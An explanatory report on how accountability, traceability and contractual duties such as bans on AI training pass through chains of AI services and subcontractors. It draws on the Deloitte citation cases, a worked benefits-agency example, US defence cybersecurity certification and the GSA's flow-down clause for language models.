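# Tracing accountability through nested chains of AI delegation in contracted work

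## How contracted work comes to rest on a chain of AI services

Organisations that hire contractors have always had to deal with contractors passing part of the work to someone else. AI services add further steps. A consultancy may use a software product that sends text to a language model run by another company. An AI agent, a system that plans steps and calls other software to carry them out, may hand parts of the task to other agents. A delegation chain is the sequence of parties and AI systems through which a task passes from the buyer to whatever finally carries it out. Lawyers, procurement officials and computer scientists ask whether the duties a buyer imposes still bind the companies at the far end of such a chain, and whether anyone can show afterwards who did what.

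### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In one well-documented case, the consulting firm Deloitte wrote the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The framework is the set of rules and software the government uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department hired Deloitte in December 2024, for about A$440,000, to check whether the system worked as intended under law and policy. Deloitte delivered the final report in July 2025.

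On 22 August a journalist told the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations that a welfare academic had found serious errors in the references. The department (2025) later released the correspondence. The journalist's list included two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists, and a real article by Terry Carney cited under a false title.

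The employment department knew about only some of Deloitte's use of AI, as Deloitte explained in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released. For the analysis of the system's code, Deloitte had submitted a proposal covering tools, risks and safeguards, and the employment department had agreed to a set of tools based on ChatGPT, which ran under the department's own licence and on its own Microsoft Azure account. Shortly before delivery, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house platform that draws on OpenAI models through Azure, to shorten a summary of a Federal Court case and to complete and format the citations. Staff reviewed the output and caught some of the errors.

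Both uses relied on OpenAI's technology, so the department's awareness of one and not the other had more to do with the contracts than with the technology. For the code analysis, the department held the licence and the account, so it could in principle set the terms and look at the records. For the citations, it depended on Deloitte for any information. Deloitte wrote to the finance department that it had informed the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations of the nature and cause of the errors. The employment department disputed this in a letter of 8 September, saying that Deloitte's staff had apologised for badly transcribed references but had never mentioned AI as the cause. According to the letter, Deloitte also acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

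The department demanded the final instalment back. Finance officials told senators in October that Deloitte had repaid A$97,587, less than a quarter of the contract's value, and that the officials had learned of the errors from the press, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). In an apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The covering letter for the firm's corrected report listed a new note on the agreed code-analysis tools among the changes, but no note on the tools that had produced the false citations.

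Disclosure would have told the department where to look, but it would not have corrected the footnotes. In October 2026 Western Australia sought a refund from Deloitte for a A$166,000 study of university mergers, in which the firm had stated that it used generative AI to gather research, summarise and proofread. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* that the study still cited sources that do not exist. Its appendix also gave a total of A$399 million for costs that added up to A$659 million, though nobody has established that AI caused the arithmetic error.

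### A longer chain

Deloitte's chain was short, and the buyer could identify the responsible firm from the cover of the report. A longer chain could be built from ordinary commercial services. For example, a public benefits agency might hire a consultancy to summarise appeals against the agency's decisions. The consultancy uses a document platform that runs an orchestrating agent, an AI agent that splits a task and assigns the parts to other models, agents or tools. This agent calls a commercial model through a cloud host and calls a translation company's agent for letters in other languages. The translation company runs an open-weight model on rented servers. Anyone can download and run the parameters of such a model without further dealings with its maker.

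| Tier | Party | Part in the task | Contracts upward with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Benefits agency | Decides the appeals | |
| 1 | Consultancy | Delivers the summaries | Benefits agency |
| 2 | Document platform | Stores the files, runs the orchestrating agent | Consultancy |
| 3 | Cloud host | Gives access to the commercial model | Document platform |
| 3 | Translation company | Runs the translation agent | Document platform |
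| 4 | Developer of the commercial model | Supplies the model to the host | Cloud host |
| 4 | Server rental company | Rents out the machines for translation | Translation company |
| 4 | Maker of the open-weight model | Published the model | Translation company, by licence only |

Suppose the agency has stopped a man's disability payment. He appeals with four pages in Vietnamese and a letter from his doctor. A consultancy employee uploads the file, and the orchestrating agent detects the language and sends the pages to the translation agent. The orchestrating agent then sends the English text through the cloud host to the commercial model, which returns half a page. The employee reads it and forwards it to the agency. By then the man's medical details have passed through the systems of five companies: the consultancy, the platform, the translation company, the owner of the rented servers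 and the cloud host. The developer of the commercial model may be a sixth, depending on how the host runs it.

A party's tier is the number of contracts between it and the buyer. The consultancy is at tier one because it holds the contract with the buyer, which makes it the prime contractor. A subcontractor is a firm that the prime contractor hires to do part of the work, and it may hire others in turn. The chain of contracts does not always match the path of the data. The maker of the open-weight model is at tier four, although it never receives any part of the appeal and does not know that the translation company exists.

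Tiers matter because of privity, the general rule that only the parties to a contract can enforce it or be bound by it. If the platform promises the consultancy to delete files after thirty days and keeps them for a year, the consultancy can sue for breach. The agency that supplied the files generally cannot. The man who wrote the appeal has no contract with any of the companies. Buyers usually try to address this problem with flow-down clauses, which are terms that the contractor must repeat in its own contracts with suppliers.

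### How an agent's call differs from hiring a subcontractor

Hiring a subcontractor is slow and visible. Someone picks a firm and agrees a price, and both sides sign before the work starts, so the buyer can ask for the firm's name. Australia's Department of Finance made use of this when it suspended the firm McNair from its panel of approved advisers in August 2024. According to the department's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), a briefing for a Senate hearing, officials also directed all suppliers of government campaign advertising not to subcontract to McNair. Such an instruction works if the suppliers know whom they are hiring.

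An orchestrating agent may choose its delegate while the task is already under way. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, describes four options open to the agent. It can do the work itself, pass it to a sub-agent whose abilities it fully knows, pass it to an outside agent it already trusts, or pass it to one it has never worked with. The delegated task may take an instant or run for weeks. In the benefits example, the translation takes a few seconds, and the working relationship with the translation company is over by the time the consultancy's employee sees the summary.

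The terms also differ. A platform typically gains access to an outside service by accepting click-through terms, which the supplier writes and the customer accepts by ticking a box or using the service. An engineer at the platform may have accepted them long before the agency signed anything with the consultancy. The terms were not negotiated, so the agency's requirements could not have come up. If the translation company's terms allow it to keep texts to improve its product, those terms apply to the man's medical letter, whatever the agency wrote into its own contract.

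It is also unclear whether such a call counts as subcontracting. Australia's Supplier Code of Conduct, as the Department of Finance summarises it, covers suppliers, their personnel and their subcontractors. A consultancy could fairly argue that a document platform is a tool like a word processor, and that no buyer expects to approve word processors. The agency could answer that the translation company does the same work as a translation bureau, which would plainly be a subcontractor. The agency's argument is stronger where the outside service performs a distinct part of the promised work, but a dispute is more likely if the contract doesn't say whether such services count as subcontractors.

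People who take on subcontracted work also tend to ask questions when an instruction looks odd. Tomašev and colleagues borrow a term from organisation theory, the "zone of indifference", for the range of instructions that a delegate carries out without thinking about them. They find that this zone is wide in current AI systems, because a model complies unless a request triggers a safety rule. When A delegates to B and B to C, a small misunderstanding can therefore pass down the whole chain. If the orchestrating agent asks for a "brief" translation, the translation agent may leave out the dates on the doctor's letter, and no later agent will query the omission.

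Agents do not yet hand work to unfamiliar services on every job. Tomašev and colleagues describe delegation in today's multi-agent systems as hard-coded and highly constrained. A platform whose agent can call only two services, both on a fixed list, could easily give the agency that list. Identifying the services involved becomes harder as the platform gives its agent more freedom to choose them.

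### The duties that have to travel

A benefits agency will want three kinds of promise about its appeals: on oversight, on data use and on behaviour.

Oversight duties concern human checking and control. The agency might require that a qualified person compare every summary with the original appeal before an official relies on it. Only the consultancy can perform this duty, but it needs information from further down the chain to do so properly. A reviewer who does not know that a machine translated the letter will compare the summary with the English text and find that they agree, even if the translation is wrong.

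Duties on data use limit what anyone may do with the information. Here the agency might forbid every party to train a model on the appeals. The ban does little unless it binds each company that handles the text, because a single company that keeps a copy for training can defeat it.

A behaviour duty sets limits on what the AI systems may do, whoever runs them. For instance, they may summarise an appeal but may not recommend whether it should succeed. To implement that rule, someone has to turn a sentence in a contract into instructions for a model and make sure each agent passes them on intact to the next.

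### Tracing, attributing, answering and paying

People often use "accountability" for several things, each of which can exist without the others. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct which parties and systems took part in an action. Attribution means establishing which participant's act or omission caused an outcome. Accountability is a named party's duty to explain an outcome and face consequences for it. Liability is a legal obligation to bear the loss.

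Traceability can exist without attribution. Deloitte could name both tools its staff had used on the citations, but in its letter to the finance department it blamed "the generative AI tools" together and did not say which tool invented which book. In the benefits example, a complete log might show that the translation agent and the commercial model both handled the man's letter, but it would not show which of them lost the doctor's dates if neither company kept the text it received and returned.

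A Canadian case comes close to attribution without accountability. Canadian Accountant reports that Deloitte admitted AI had produced false citations in a C$1.6 million report on the health workforce for the government of Newfoundland and Labrador. Yet a watchdog concluded that it could not investigate the firm's use of AI (Brake, 2026, *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*). *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren* (2022) sets out the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability as a relationship with five components: an actor, a forum to which the actor must answer, the relation between them, the content of the answer, and possible consequences. Here the actor was known and had admitted what happened, but one obvious forum lacked the power to act on the admission. Other routes stayed open, and the province rewrote its tender templates in January 2026.

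A party can also be accountable without being liable. Suppose a tribunal calls on the benefits agency to explain why it relied on a faulty summary, and orders it to decide the appeal again. The agency has then had to explain itself and face a consequence, but the man may still have no legal claim against anyone for the months he spent without his payment. Conversely, a party can be liable without a full account of what went wrong. Deloitte repaid the instalment although nobody had publicly identified which tool produced which errors, because it had promised the whole report and was responsible for all of it.

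### The problem of many hands

These separations reflect the old "many hands" problem, which the law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises as the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for an outcome that several people helped to produce. Scholars had recognised by the 1990s that computing makes this problem worse, because groups and organisations, rather than lone programmers, produce most software.

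Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that AI services change the problem again. The older discussion of many hands was mostly about people building one system, often inside one organisation. In an algorithmic supply chain, separate companies run parts that are connected by data flows and produce the outcome together. Responsibility is spread across these firms, and each has what Cobbe and colleagues call an accountability horizon, a limit to how far along the chain it can see. Suppliers offer AI as a service on terms that settle much of the liability in advance. Because the chains cross borders, companies can place activities where the rules suit them. According to a review in the law journal Jotwell, this is a challenge for regulators because most proposed rules assume that some entity controls the system and can answer for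 it, when often there may be no single entity that could legitimately do so.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) helps to explain why a firm sees so little, giving three reasons why knowledge of a risk fails to reach the eventual user. Suppliers keep it to themselves, probably for commercial confidentiality. A supplier may not know that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several components interact, and so appear only once the whole system is in use.

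Such an interaction can arise through system prompts, the standing instructions that a company adds ahead of a user's text. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in a chain can add its own, often without the others knowing, and asks whether a firm should answer only for its own additions or also for their combined effect. For example, the consultancy might instruct the system to keep every summary under 150 words, while the platform instructs it to leave out health details to protect privacy. Each instruction is sensible on its own, but together they could remove the grounds of a disability appeal from the summary.

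The Deloitte case provides an objection to this. The department did not need to trace who did what, because it had one contract with one firm, and that firm owed it a sound report whatever had happened further down the chain. Prime contracting is partly a way to make one firm answerable for the work of many, and it works fairly well for recovering money. But it protects only the buyer, and only against losses that money can repair. A refund does not remove the man's medical letter from a training set or give him a claim of his own, nor does it help the agency identify which component to replace before the next appeal. For those purposes, someone has to trace the chain beyond the first contractor. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* similarly proposes allocating responsibility by each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, without reducing what the regulated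 user owes.

Outsiders can trace only part of these chains. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model providers, searched the public web month by month from November 2022, and used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 documents. They found about 9,700 organisations. Their sources were mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs, so private deals are missing, and coverage is thinner for companies further from the large model providers. Such a search would miss links like a small translation company's server rental. Even a complete map would show only which companies do business with each other, and the benefits agency would still need records from inside the chain to learn which of them had handled a particular appeal.

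## Flow-down clauses: copying a duty from one contract to the next

If the benefits agency's contract bans training AI on the appeals, the ban directly binds only the consultancy. The agency needs flow-down clauses to bind the other companies. Governments have long used these clauses to apply rules on wages, security and other matters to companies they have no direct contract with.

### How a clause moves down the chain

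The agency first bars the contractor from using the appeals to train a model or letting anyone else do so. It then orders the contractor to include the clause in any subcontract under which another company will handle the appeals. If the consultancy has to repeat only the ban, the platform receives the ban but no duty to pass it on, and the clause stops at tier two. The consultancy must also copy the order to include the clause, so that the platform has to put it in its contract with the translation company.

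The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Contract Terms and Conditions Required To Implement Statutes or Executive Orders* (2026), a standard clause for US federal purchases of commercial goods and services, requires a small-business clause to be passed down in this way. Larger subcontractors whose contracts exceed a set value must include the small-business clause in lower-tier subcontracts that offer opportunities for further subcontracting.

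Few contracts include such clauses in full. Drafters usually incorporate them by reference, citing each clause's number, title and date, and the full text then binds the parties as if it were on the page. The standard clause for commercial purchases lists seven clauses that always apply and just over seventy more that the contracting officer, who signs for the government, can select. Incorporation by reference keeps the wording identical across contracts, but it also lets a company take on a duty that nobody there has read. A sales manager at the translation company would see only a number and a title, and the engineer who decides how long the servers keep each text might not see the citation at all.

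Some words change their meaning when a clause is copied into the next contract. In the agency's contract, "the contractor" is the consultancy, which must report any breach to the agency. In the platform's copy, "the contractor" has to mean the platform, but it may be unclear who should receive the report. If the platform reports to the consultancy, the report moves up one contract at a time, and each company has a reason to settle the matter quietly before telling the next. If the platform reports directly to the agency, it has to admit its mistakes to its customer's customer.

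The parties also have to enforce the duty one contract at a time, because of privity. Suppose the server rental company keeps copies of the appeals and trains a model on them. The agency can claim against the consultancy, the consultancy against the platform, the platform against the translation company, and the translation company against the server company. Each claimant has to learn of the breach, have the ban in its contract, and think the claim worth its cost. The sequence ends at the first company that has gone bankrupt or left the clause out. The agency may still get money from the consultancy, but generally only the translation company can go to court to make the server company delete the copies.

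A buyer can avoid part of this problem by having every tier grant it a direct right to examine records. On many contracts, the standard clause lets the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, examine a contractor's records until three years after the final payment. One alternative version extends this right to subcontractors' records and must be included in all subcontracts. Neither version requires a company to create records it would not otherwise keep. If the platform never logs its agent's calls, auditors with full access to its records may still be unable to learn which company translated the letter.

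### Repeating words and securing compliance

Some flow-downs are mandatory because a regulation or the buyer's contract requires the contractor to repeat the clause. Others are negotiated, and the contractor adds them because it needs its suppliers' help to keep its own promise. If the agency's contract forbids training by anyone, the consultancy will want the same ban in its contract with the platform, even if it isn't required to repeat it. Otherwise it might have to compensate the agency for something the platform was free to do. A mandatory clause is easier to obtain, since the contractor can truthfully tell suppliers that it has no choice. A supplier may refuse a negotiated clause or ask for more money, and a small platform has little hope of changing a large cloud host's terms.

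The duty to repeat a clause, often written as "shall include", also differs from the duty to secure compliance with it, often written as "shall ensure". If the translation company trains on the letters although its contract forbids this, the consultancy has met a duty to include the ban but broken a duty to ensure that suppliers obey it. A duty to ensure looks better for the agency, but the consultancy has no contract with the translation company and no access to its systems, so it will probably ask the platform for an attestation, a supplier's signed statement that it complies. The platform will ask the translation company for another, and these statements may go unchecked.

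### Cybersecurity in US defence contracts

The Pentagon has spent years trying to rely on more than signed statements. Its main cybersecurity clause, DFARS 252.204-7012 in the defence supplement to the federal purchasing rules, protects sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings. A contractor that holds such information must report cyber incidents and meet NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It must also include the clause in any subcontract that will involve the information, and the clause requires subcontractors to do the same.

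The duty therefore applies to any company that receives the data, whatever its tier. A machine shop at tier four has to protect the drawings it receives, but a tier-one caterer that receives none does not have the duty. The benefits agency could use the same trigger and bind every company that handles the text of an appeal, however many contracts away it is.

For a long time the Pentagon mostly took contractors' word that they met the requirements. It established the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In November 2021 the department announced a simpler version and said it would suspend the pilot then under way, as GAO noted in an earlier review. The programme later restarted. Its final rule, the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC)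 Program* (2024), gives its purpose as verifying that contractors have put the safeguards in place.

A second rule, published in the Federal Register (2025), brought CMMC into contracts. Under this rule, subcontractors too have to enter their self-assessment results in a government database and affirm that they continue to comply. The buyer therefore gets information about companies with which it has no contract, without relying on each tier to pass it up. But a false entry also misleads the buyer directly, and the department planned to add outside checks. Self-assessments began in November 2025, and many contractors would have needed an assessment by an accredited private firm from 10 November 2026. The research organisation MITRE (2024) had supported outside checks in its comments on the proposed rule, calling in-person, independent audits "a fundamental necessity" to ensure that contractors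 carry out the clause.

### The suspension of third-party assessments

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments and gave a task force 60 days to review the whole programme. Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* quotes Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, blaming "prohibitive compliance costs and unacceptable bureaucratic burdens", especially for small businesses. According to Small Business Administration estimates cited by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), compliance could cost a small firm up to about $593,800 per certification with an outside assessment, or $388,600 if it could assess itself, and many small contractors had left defence work or were considering it.

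There were also too few assessors, according to *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two months before the suspension, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cited experts who said there were only around 100 and the programme needed thousands.

The cost argument is weak because most of the money seems to go on safeguards and paperwork, not on the assessor. By the Small Business Administration's own figures, a firm that assesses itself still pays about two thirds as much as one that hires an assessor, though the comparison is rough because the two figures describe different groups of firms. Contractors' answers to the Pentagon's request for comments suggest the same. Federal News Network obtained the gist of internal summaries covering 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry.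 According to *CMMC Pause*, an account of this reporting by the security company Hive Systems, respondents often mentioned software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty about which information needed protection. Some also complained about assessment fees.

The suspension did not remove those other costs, because the underlying duties stayed in force. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) lists the main ones: the clause itself, the NIST requirements, the scores in the government database, incident reporting and self-assessments. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department is also still conducting its own evaluations.

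On 3 September the Pentagon made the suspension binding on its contracting officers through a class deviation, a memo that overrides the usual rules for a whole class of contracts, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026). *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), issued by the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, requires officers to amend open solicitations as soon as practicable. They must remove the suspended requirement from existing contracts before exercising the next option to extend, or at the next routine amendment. Officers may still require self-assessments. The duty therefore still binds the same tiers, but the department has given up the independent check it had planned.

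The review was due on 11 September. Two days earlier, Davies said that the department had received more than 1,100 responses and that over half supported the pause. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on 27 October that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. Hive Systems describes them as clearer guidance for assessors, better marking of sensitive information, credit for work done under other security frameworks, more flexible deadlines for fixing gaps, a newer edition of the NIST requirements, and possibly a narrower restart of the outside assessments. At the end of October, the department had not approved any of these options.

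### How far a buyer can trust a signed statement

In June 2026 the US Justice Department settled with Logzone, a contractor that had allegedly given itself a nearly perfect cybersecurity score. A Pentagon audit found the score "wildly inaccurate", in Washington Technology's words, and the company paid about $500,000. Such cases usually rest on the False Claims Act, which makes a company liable if it knowingly presents a false claim for government money or causes another company to present one. Liability for causing a false claim is one of the few ways around privity, because it lets the government in principle pursue a subcontractor with which it has no contract.

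The law applies only to knowing falsehoods, including reckless ones, and someone has to find them before it can be enforced. Logzone's score looked fine until auditors compared it with the company's systems. A supplier that honestly misreads the requirements may submit an equally wrong score without committing fraud, leaving the buyer's data just as much at risk.

One settlement cannot show how common wrong scores are, since investigators choose where to look. The wider evidence is suggestive, but much of it comes from interested parties. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, reports that two industry surveys in August 2026 found that contractors' confidence was rising while their ability to prove compliance lagged. The companies behind the surveys, Kiteworks and CyberSheath, sell compliance products and services. The Cyber AB, which accredits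 the assessors, told the Pentagon that there is "absolutely no substitute" for third-party checks, but it would also lose if those checks were abolished.

The complaints about cost may be better evidence, because the people complaining were not trying to discredit self-assessment. Contractors with sensitive information should have had the safeguards for years. If many of them now find the safeguards too expensive to install, some probably scored themselves too generously or did not comply. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that firms' difficulty in meeting the existing standards contributed to the halt. Some respondents may have been newcomers who had never held such information, so the complaints do not show how common false scores are either.

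The Department of War's rules on banned Chinese telecommunications equipment allow a contracting officer to rely on a bidder's statement that it does not supply such equipment, unless the officer has an independent reason to question it. This is sensible when officials handle many bids and most bidders tell the truth. But an official at the benefits agency would almost never have an independent reason to doubt the translation company's statement that it does not train on customers' letters. A cybersecurity auditor can test whether a firm controls access to its files, but it is much harder to establish that a letter was never used for training, because a model trained on it may translate no differently from one that wasn't.

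### What commercial buying leaves out

US purchasing rules exempt suppliers of commercial goods and services, meaning the kinds sold to private customers, from many government clauses. Companies with thousands of private customers are reluctant to rewrite their contracts for one public buyer, and a long list of special terms may keep them from selling to the government at all. The exemption is widest for off-the-shelf items, which the government buys in the same form as everyone else. For example, the CMMC contract rule did not apply to awards that were solely for such items.

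For commercial subcontracts, the Federal Acquisition Regulation limits mandatory flow-down to a list of clauses. The March 2026 version has 27 entries, including clauses on whistleblowers, human trafficking, drones from certain foreign makers, the donation of excess food and, in FAR 52.204-30, products banned by federal supply-chain security orders. None is specifically about AI. The list includes a clause on privacy training but omits "Privacy or Security Safeguards", a clause that a contracting officer can impose on the contractor. If the benefits agency were a US federal agency, the standard rules could require the platform to train its staff in privacy, but they would not require the consultancy to pass on the safeguards clause.

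Beyond the listed clauses, the consultancy may add what the regulation calls "a minimal number of additional clauses" that it needs to satisfy its own obligations. A ban on training would qualify, but the consultancy would have to negotiate it, and the platform could refuse. Agencies can also write their own clauses, as the General Services Administration has done for language models.

Congress has since moved to shorten the list for defence through the fiscal year 2026 defence authorisation act, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1821 requires the Pentagon to draw up a list of the defence-specific clauses that apply to its commercial purchases (Barbee-Garrett, Lynch and colleagues, 2025, *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). Section 1824 prohibits the department from making any defence clause that is not on this list a mandatory flow-down in commercial subcontracts.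 The change may be slow, because some of the act's provisions take effect only once officials have amended the regulations, which can take two to four years or longer, according to Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act’s*.

Contractors must currently repeat the cybersecurity clause in subcontracts, including commercial ones, if the work involves the protected information. The requirement will continue for commercial subcontracts only if the Pentagon puts the clause on the new list. A future defence clause on AI would also have to be on the list for contractors to be required to repeat it in commercial subcontracts.

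This exemption matters for AI because organisations mostly buy AI commercially. In the benefits example, the platform, the cloud host, the developer of the commercial model, the translation company and the server rental company all sell to private customers on more or less standard terms. The exemption therefore covers almost everything below the consultancy, which is also where the agency can see least of what happens to the appeals. The agency can still claim compensation if the consultancy breaks its own promise, and it has whatever protections the suppliers' standard terms include. If those terms already forbid training on customers' texts, the exemption may make little difference to the agency, at least until a supplier changes them.

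### How many contracts a clause survives

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how small losses add up. Once the agency has signed with the consultancy, its ban on training has to enter five further contracts to bind every company that handles the text. The consultancy must put it into its contract with the platform, and the platform into its contracts with the cloud host and the translation company. The cloud host must then bind the developer of the commercial model, and the translation company must bind the server rental company. The maker of the open-weight model receives no data, so its licence does not count here. If each link passes the ban on intact with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all five keep it with probability

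0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

The route from the consultancy down to the server company has only three links, and the ban survives all three with probability 0.73. That figure overstates the protection a ban on training gives, because any single company can defeat the ban. For the ban to bind every company with probability 0.9, each link would have to hold with probability of about 0.98.

The links are unlikely to be independent, however. If all five contracts cite the same regulation or copy the same template, they will tend to hold or fail together, and the true figure will be above 0.59. It would reach 0.9 if one failure always meant all five failed. Success in one contract can also make failure in another more likely. Suppose the platform's only lawyer has time to negotiate with the cloud host but not the translation company, and accepts the translation company's terms as they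 stand. The chance that both contracts include the ban is then lower than it would be if the links were independent. With every link at 0.9, the overall figure would fall to 0.5 if no two links ever failed at once.

The 0.9 figure is probably too high for terms that a customer accepts by ticking a box. If the platform accepts both its suppliers' terms this way, and only half of such terms forbid training, the chance that the ban reaches every company falls to about 0.18, with the other three links still at 0.9. The calculation covers only the wording of the contracts, and a company may sign the ban and still train on the letters.

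## The US General Services Administration's clause for language models

The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, spent much of 2026 writing a flow-down clause for AI. The clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, is part of GSA's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA intended it for several government-wide contracts, which other agencies also buy through. The best known is the Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts for commercial goods and services. GSA published three versions of the clause in under seven months, each with a different test for which companies below the contractor the duties should apply to.

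### Answering for every service provider

GSA released the first draft on 6 March. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required contracting officers to insert the clause in every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". The contractor was responsible for its "service providers". The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) points out that these providers might not be subcontractors.

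Under this draft, the consultancy in the benefits example might have had to answer for the developer of the commercial model, even though it has no contract with that developer. This would suit the agency, which could pursue one firm no matter what went wrong. But the consultancy could not make the developer promise anything, so it could only rely on the developer's standard terms, raise its price to cover the risk, or turn down the work.

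The draft also banned AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of firms that sell to the government, replied that American AI companies themselves use foreign training data, overseas developers and open-source software written by people in many countries. Taken literally, the ban might have left very few AI products that agencies could buy.

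GSA released the draft as part of a routine update to the Schedule, not through formal rulemaking. It accepted comments until 3 April and then held the clause back (GSA, 2026). The 4 June update still did not include it. Federal Schedules' *GSA MAS Refresh 32* (2026), a guide for bidders, attributes the delay to industry feedback.

### Duties by role

The second draft appeared in the Federal Register on 17 June. In the notice, GSA left open whether it would issue the clause as a deviation, begin formal rulemaking, or do both. The new draft covered only large language models (LLMs) and sorted the companies in the supply chain into four roles: developer, operator, integrator and service provider. The clause's requirements had to flow down to companies in all four roles. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions to industry,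 including an exception for trade secrets and a chance to fix problems before the government terminates a contract for cause.

Tying duties to roles makes some sense, since a developer knows how it trained a model and an operator decides how long to keep a customer's text. But a company can have a role in the supply chain without signing a contract there. The maker of the open-weight model in the benefits example is plainly a developer, but it signs nothing with the people who download its model. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) noted that the requirements would reach companies outside the prime contract, and *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) noted that the draft left the problem of privity unsolved.

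### Duties that follow the data

GSA received more than 75 comments by the August deadline. Many dealt with models that one company publishes and another runs, according to the FedScoop news report *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

Companies that publish models and companies that build products on them gave GSA nearly opposite advice. The chipmaker Nvidia, which also publishes models, objected that the draft placed duties on publishers who might never receive government data. Nvidia argued that these publishers could not fulfil the duties, so the clause would shut open models out of government contracts. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) also asked GSA to exclude developers of open-source and open-weight models who host no service themselves. BSA, a trade association for business software companies, wanted GSA to limit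 the clause to developers and to cover service providers only if they built and ran custom systems for the government. Palantir, which offers other companies' models through its own platform, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for every aspect of how someone else's AI functions.

Each side had a point about a different duty, since a publisher cannot protect data it never receives and a platform cannot retrain another company's model. But if GSA had granted both requests in full, the clause would not have protected some government data. When a standard commercial platform ran a downloaded model, the clause would have covered neither the platform, which had not developed the model, nor the publisher, which hosted nothing.

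GSA mostly took Nvidia's side. Bruce Andrews, the company's head of external affairs, had written that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA issued the final text at the end of September. It drops the four roles and applies the flow-down only to subcontractors that handle government data (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

The agency also accepted a suggestion much like one from Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University. The final text defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the AI and that reveal how the government works, even if only in combination. In the benefits example, no single entry in the platform's logs would be sensitive, but together they might show that the benefits agency had tripled the number of appeals it sent from one region.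 That could reveal a change of policy before the agency announced it.

Earlier drafts required models to follow "unbiased AI principles", a phrase from a 2025 executive order. GSA removed most of this language and now asks for "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and to have them acknowledge uncertainty. But it kept a right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports an objection from Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that people could take "ideological content" to mean very different things.

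Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the whole clause, and the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued that contractors "can only be responsible for matters within their control". GSA granted neither request in full. The prime contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause, but several of its duties are now judged by the effort it makes. The final text is stricter than the June draft on suspension. The government may now suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the draft allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with performance problems.

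### What the final clause requires

According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause defines a subcontractor as any company that supplies goods or services to the prime contractor, or to another subcontractor, in connection with the contract and that processes, transmits or handles government data. The contractor is required to pass the clause only to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM that processes the data.

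The contractor must use "best efforts" to conduct due diligence when it selects and oversees subcontractors. It must be able to show compliance through its flow-down clauses, its subcontractors' attestations and records of its own checks. American courts disagree about whether "best efforts" requires more than "reasonable efforts", and the clause uses both phrases, so contractors may not know how much checking is enough. Because all three kinds of evidence are documents, a contractor could assemble a complete file without anyone having examined a supplier's systems.

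The contractor has 72 hours to notify the contracting officer of a material violation of the clause. It has seven calendar days to report a material change that makes the model more biased, less truthful or worse at its work, or that weakens its safeguards. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, notes that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change. The agency may therefore rely on a worse model for months before learning of the change.

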